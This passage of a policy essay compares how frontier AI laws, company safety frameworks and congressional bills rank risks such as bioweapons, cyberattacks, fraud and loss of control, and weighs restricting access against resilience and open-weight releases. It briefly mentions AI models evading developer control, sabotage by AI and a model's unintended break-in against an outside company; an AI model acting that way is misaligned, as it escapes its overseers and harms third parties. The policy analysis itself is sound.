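The objection also applies more strongly to some of the four scenarios than to others. Investigators have decades of records on fraud and cybercrime, and economists can compare AI's effect on productivity with earlier forecasts. There is no similar record of AI-designed epidemics or of machines seizing a power grid. When experts rank all four together, they compare some estimates based on counted losses with others based almost entirely on judgement. They could make the ranking more useful by showing how much each estimate would have to change to alter the order. In the invented example, raising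 the estimate for the epidemic from 1% to 2% moved it from third place to first.

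## What laws and company policies put first

Experts disagree about how to rank the dangers of AI, but the people who write rules for frontier models mostly put biological weapons and cyberattacks first, with loss of control close behind. They treat the power grid mainly as a possible cyberattack target, and they leave most fraud to other laws and irrelevance to economic policy.

### What developers have to watch for

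Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a voluntary safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and describes how the company will respond if it finds them. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) objects that each company writes its own thresholds, judges its own compliance and can revise the rules at will.

Governments have added rules of their own. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are binding. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

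| Rules | Main risks covered | What the developer does when a model becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, sabotage by AI | Publishes an assessment of the risk and its safeguards |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Adds safeguards before release, or during development at the highest level |
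| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI | Tightens security and reviews the case for safety before release |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | The same four kinds of weapon, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Holds back, restricts or withdraws the model if the risk is unacceptable |
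| California's SB 53 | The same four kinds of weapon, autonomous attacks and crimes, loss of control | Follows its own published framework and reports serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Follows its own published framework and reports serious incidents within 72 hours |

The two state laws set no ability thresholds. They require a developer to publish its own and can penalise it for breaking its published commitments, but they don't let officials block a model. Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, defends this approach on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Dario Amodei gives a similar reason for Anthropic's early support of such laws. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take,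 so strict rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers.

### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI must secure a High system before deploying it. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, only a High rating in cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment. The post also raised the concern that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical models.

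That gap matters more now that OpenAI sells two models it has rated Critical in cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Britain's AI Security Institute said in December 2026 that its own tests supported the rating. OpenAI relies on safeguards and monitoring to keep customers from using the abilities that led to the rating.

Anthropic has reached a threshold too. Its policy used to require a set of stronger safeguards at each threshold. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy around regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals. According to the change log on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company can still pause development even where the policy doesn't require it.

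One of the remaining thresholds is AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. On November 10, Anthropic told American regulators that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and that a day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but they show how much a threshold can depend on the company's own forecast.

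Competition weakens the frameworks further. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". This flexibility is understandable, because a company that stops alone may lose customers without making anyone safer, but no company will stop if each waits for the others to stop first.

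### Why biology and hacking appear almost everywhere

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. An engineered epidemic would clearly be severe and irreversible. A large cyberattack can happen suddenly, and the hacking tests of 2026 leave little doubt that one is plausible.

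Whether a risk can be measured may affect its priority as much as how severe it is. Before releasing a model, a developer can ask it virology questions or have it attack a simulated network. The results may be hard to interpret, as the biology trials showed, but they give the developer something to act on. No comparable test exists for a society's growing dependence on AI.

Rules about a few models also work best against harms that those models make much easier. If only the best models can help someone plan a sophisticated attack, a rule that covers half a dozen companies could delay the attack, but it would barely affect a scam that someone can run with an older model.

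The grid benefits from this focus on hacking, and it also has rules of its own. American grid operators must follow cybersecurity standards, and the EU's AI Act treats AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk. The EU code of practice also gives the grid some priority, since a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, compared with ten days for a death.

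The rules deal less well with the gradual handover of decisions to AI. A company could pass every test for cyberattacks and loss of control while its customers forget how to run a control room without its product. New York's requirement that utilities report their use of AI comes closer to addressing this problem than any of the frontier AI rules.

### Why fraud falls under other laws

Fraud is already a crime, whether or not the criminal uses AI, and the rules that address it don't depend on how capable the model is. Prosecutors can charge the criminal, consumer agencies can act against companies that deceive their customers, and payment rules can require banks to refund victims. American law also restricts automated calls that use an artificial voice, and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that the restriction covers AI-generated voices.

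Fraudsters also use ordinary abilities, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology*. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to willing customers or to scam victims. A developer could prevent the scam only by making the model refuse a great deal of honest work. An email provider or a bank has a better chance of stopping the fraud because it can see who is sending the message or receiving the money.

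OpenAI has treated persuasion in much the same way. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind and the EU code still track harmful manipulation, but they mean large-scale manipulation, not an ordinary romance scam.

Leaving fraud to other laws is mostly sensible, but it works only if those laws put the cost on someone who can prevent the crime. British refund rules make banks pay but not social networks, and a stricter test for frontier models would not change that.

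### Why irrelevance appears in growth plans

Governments address the fear of missing out on AI through their growth plans, because a safety regulator can order a company to hold back a dangerous model but has no way to make a disappointing one useful.

*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, treats slow adoption as a serious problem, particularly in large organisations and in fields such as healthcare. It attributes this to distrust, complicated rules and poor understanding of the technology, and proposes places where companies can test AI under looser rules. The plan is mainly about growth, but it has a security section that calls for screening DNA orders placed by federally funded researchers and for government tests of frontier models. Biological threats and cyberattacks are the dangers for which it proposes specific measures.

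The EU puts more emphasis on building its own computing power. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the European Commission planned seven "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, for about €30 billion. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological independence.

The American measures are meant to prevent AI from being underused, while the European centres are meant to keep Europe from depending on other countries' AI. Neither would help much if the technology stalled, and a stall would be more expensive under the European plan because the public would own a share of the idle computers.

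### Anthropic's plan for governments

By the middle of 2026, some companies were asking for rules stricter than disclosure requirements. In June Anthropic (2026) published a framework for governments that covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic chose these four risks because the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term.

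The rules would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their best models. The evaluator would publish a review, including any disagreement with the company about the level of risk.

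Anthropic was less definite about how a government should stop a dangerous model. In one version, an agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. It could act if the developer skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access. It could also act if the developer's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, the law might forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk, or require it to go to court first.

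Anthropic showed members of Congress a narrower draft bill, according to Politico's account, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds for casualties and damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

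The word "imminent" could matter a great deal, because a test may show that a model would help someone build a weapon but rarely shows that anyone is about to try. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft bill arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. After similar complaints from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

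### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress by December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
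|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government standards apply, even to models that a company uses only internally |

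The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one with sponsors from both parties. In a November outline, the sponsors promised fines for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Under such a rule, Hugging Face might have been able to claim damages from OpenAI after the break-in of summer 2026 without showing that anyone intended it.

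The same draft would let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. This would go much further than rules about particular weapons, because it would slow AI development as a whole and delay its benefits.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the tasks would become about 14 times as long before most of the law applied. The emergency power would start almost immediately, so the government could act in the meantime, but it would have to use its least targeted power first.

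The executive branch has acted without waiting for Congress. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the American government's request, so officials could assess it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking skills. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a way to put this practice into law. That would at least give companies known rules and a way to appeal.

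### Control or distribution

Each of these proposals gives someone the power to withhold a model from others. In his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak warns that a remedy for one danger can make another worse. Governments can reduce some risks by restricting models, research and open releases, but other risks call for wide access and more openness about how governments and AI companies use the technology.

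| Outcome | Effect of restricting access | Effect of distributing AI widely |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Keeps expert help from many attackers for a while | Speeds up work on drugs and vaccines, but helps attackers too |
| Crime | Does little, because older models are good enough | Gives banks and customers better tools to detect scams |
| Attack on the grid | Delays attackers, but may leave small electricity companies without good defences | Helps defenders find and fix flaws, while attackers look for the same ones |
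| Irrelevance | Adds to underuse | Lets more people find uses for AI |

Barak worries most about concentration of power, which isn't one of the four scenarios. If only a government and a few companies have the best models, they gain an advantage over the people meant to hold them to account. AI could also remove a traditional check on power, because an AI system told to pursue a leader's opponents might not resign or talk to a journalist. Barak therefore wants courts, legislatures, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI too.

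He favours narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks, and thinks either extreme, including unlimited access, would end badly. For cybersecurity, he would put at least as much effort into helping defenders as into blocking attackers. For biology, he accepts restrictions as a way to gain time.

Amodei favours tighter control. He proposes outside tests and a government power to block models, following the example of aircraft, which manufacturers can't sell until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified them. He expects that even stricter rules will be needed if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the size of the risk depends on the safeguards developers build and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

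The strongest reason for control is that some mistakes can't be undone. A government can lift a restriction on a harmless model after six months, but it can't recall a released pathogen. The comparison with aircraft is weaker on testing, because aviation inspectors rely on decades of crash investigations and well-understood engineering, while biosecurity researchers still can't say how much a chatbot helps a beginner in a laboratory. A regulator with such uncertain tests will block safe models or approve dangerous ones, and probably both.

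Vetted access is a compromise that Anthropic already uses for biomedical research, and the company has given some defenders early access to its hacking models. This works well for a large hospital or a software company with its own security team, but less well for a rural electricity cooperative with no one to apply. The cooperative still benefits if someone else fixes the software it uses.

Both men have an interest in the answer. Barak works for OpenAI, which profits when more people use its models. Amodei runs Anthropic, which could afford licensing more easily than a small rival could, although its proposed thresholds would exempt most small developers. Their arguments still deserve a hearing, but their interests are a reason for an independent body to decide which restrictions are narrow enough.

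### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would rely much more on resilience than on deciding who gets a model. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier that attempts to stop AI from spreading are fragile because every country and company has to cooperate, the cost of building a given model keeps falling, and one leak can defeat the effort.

Resilience measures act closer to where the harm would occur. For example, a bank delays a suspicious payment, a DNA supplier checks its customer, or a grid company practises restarting without its computers. These measures work whichever model the attacker used, and many work even if the attacker used no AI. They also let everyone else keep using AI, so they cause little underuse.

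This approach has more support than readers might expect from the argument over control. About half of Anthropic's June framework consists of such measures. For biology, it mostly recommends defences that would also help against natural pandemics, such as better masks and early detection. For the grid, it proposes security staff for rural cooperatives, one-way data links that keep control equipment off the internet, and a national reserve of relays and controllers that would otherwise take a long time to replace.

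The difficulty is that, as Anthropic notes, surveillance systems and stockpiles "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis". Somebody also has to pay for them before anything has gone wrong, and politicians get little credit for preventing an epidemic. Anthropic also admits that ideas for making society resilient to loss of control are much less developed than those for biology and cyberattacks.

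Resilience suits fraud and blackouts best, because people can recover from them and learn from each failure. It protects less fully against a pathogen that could kill millions before anyone can learn from it. There, it makes sense to restrict the most useful biological help from AI while building defences, which is close to what Barak proposes. The two approaches conflict only if governments restrict that help instead of building defences.

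### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are a hard case for all three approaches because nobody can recall them after release. One remedy in Anthropic's framework, an order to restrict a model already in use, would have almost no effect on a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so officials would have to decide whether to restrict it before release.

The framework would also apply to every developer without distinguishing between open and closed models, but in practice it would restrict developers of open models most. An agency would judge a model's risk after taking "active safeguards" into account, which seems the right way to measure the danger. A closed model with dangerous knowledge might pass because its maker filters requests and watches for abuse, but the same model would probably fail if its maker published the weights, because users could then remove the safeguards.

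The American government's 2025 action plan supports open-weight models, partly because start-ups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data can run them on their own computers. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, unless their models are classed as posing systemic risk.

The effect of control depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

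These figures weaken the case for a purely American ban on open weights. If Congress had forbidden Ergo, anyone who wanted a capable open model could have downloaded a better one from China. The ban would have hurt American researchers and small companies more than attackers. This objection would not apply to an agreement that included China, but developers in both countries would then have to stop releasing open weights, which win them users.

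Restrictions on closed models still gain some time. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skill, one should match GPT-6.2 Astra by about June 2027. Software companies can fix many flaws by then, particularly if they have early access to the best closed models. Anthropic wants governments to pay for a system that can handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as now, each in under a week. Such a system could make a half-year delay very useful.

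Six months is far too short for biology, because nobody can develop a new antiviral drug, refit public buildings with better ventilation and fill national stockpiles in that time. The SAFE AI Act's ordinary rules would not even be in force by June 2027. Governments that want to restrict dangerous biological help for longer would have to change what biological knowledge open models contain, and also decide who can use closed ones.

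Some evidence suggests that developers can do this. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. The models kept their general abilities and resisted substantial attempts to teach them the missing material afterwards. They could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it, and the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on a frontier model that can search the internet or infer the missing facts. But unlike a ban, filtering would leave programmers, students and small electricity companies with nearly everything they need from open-weight AI.
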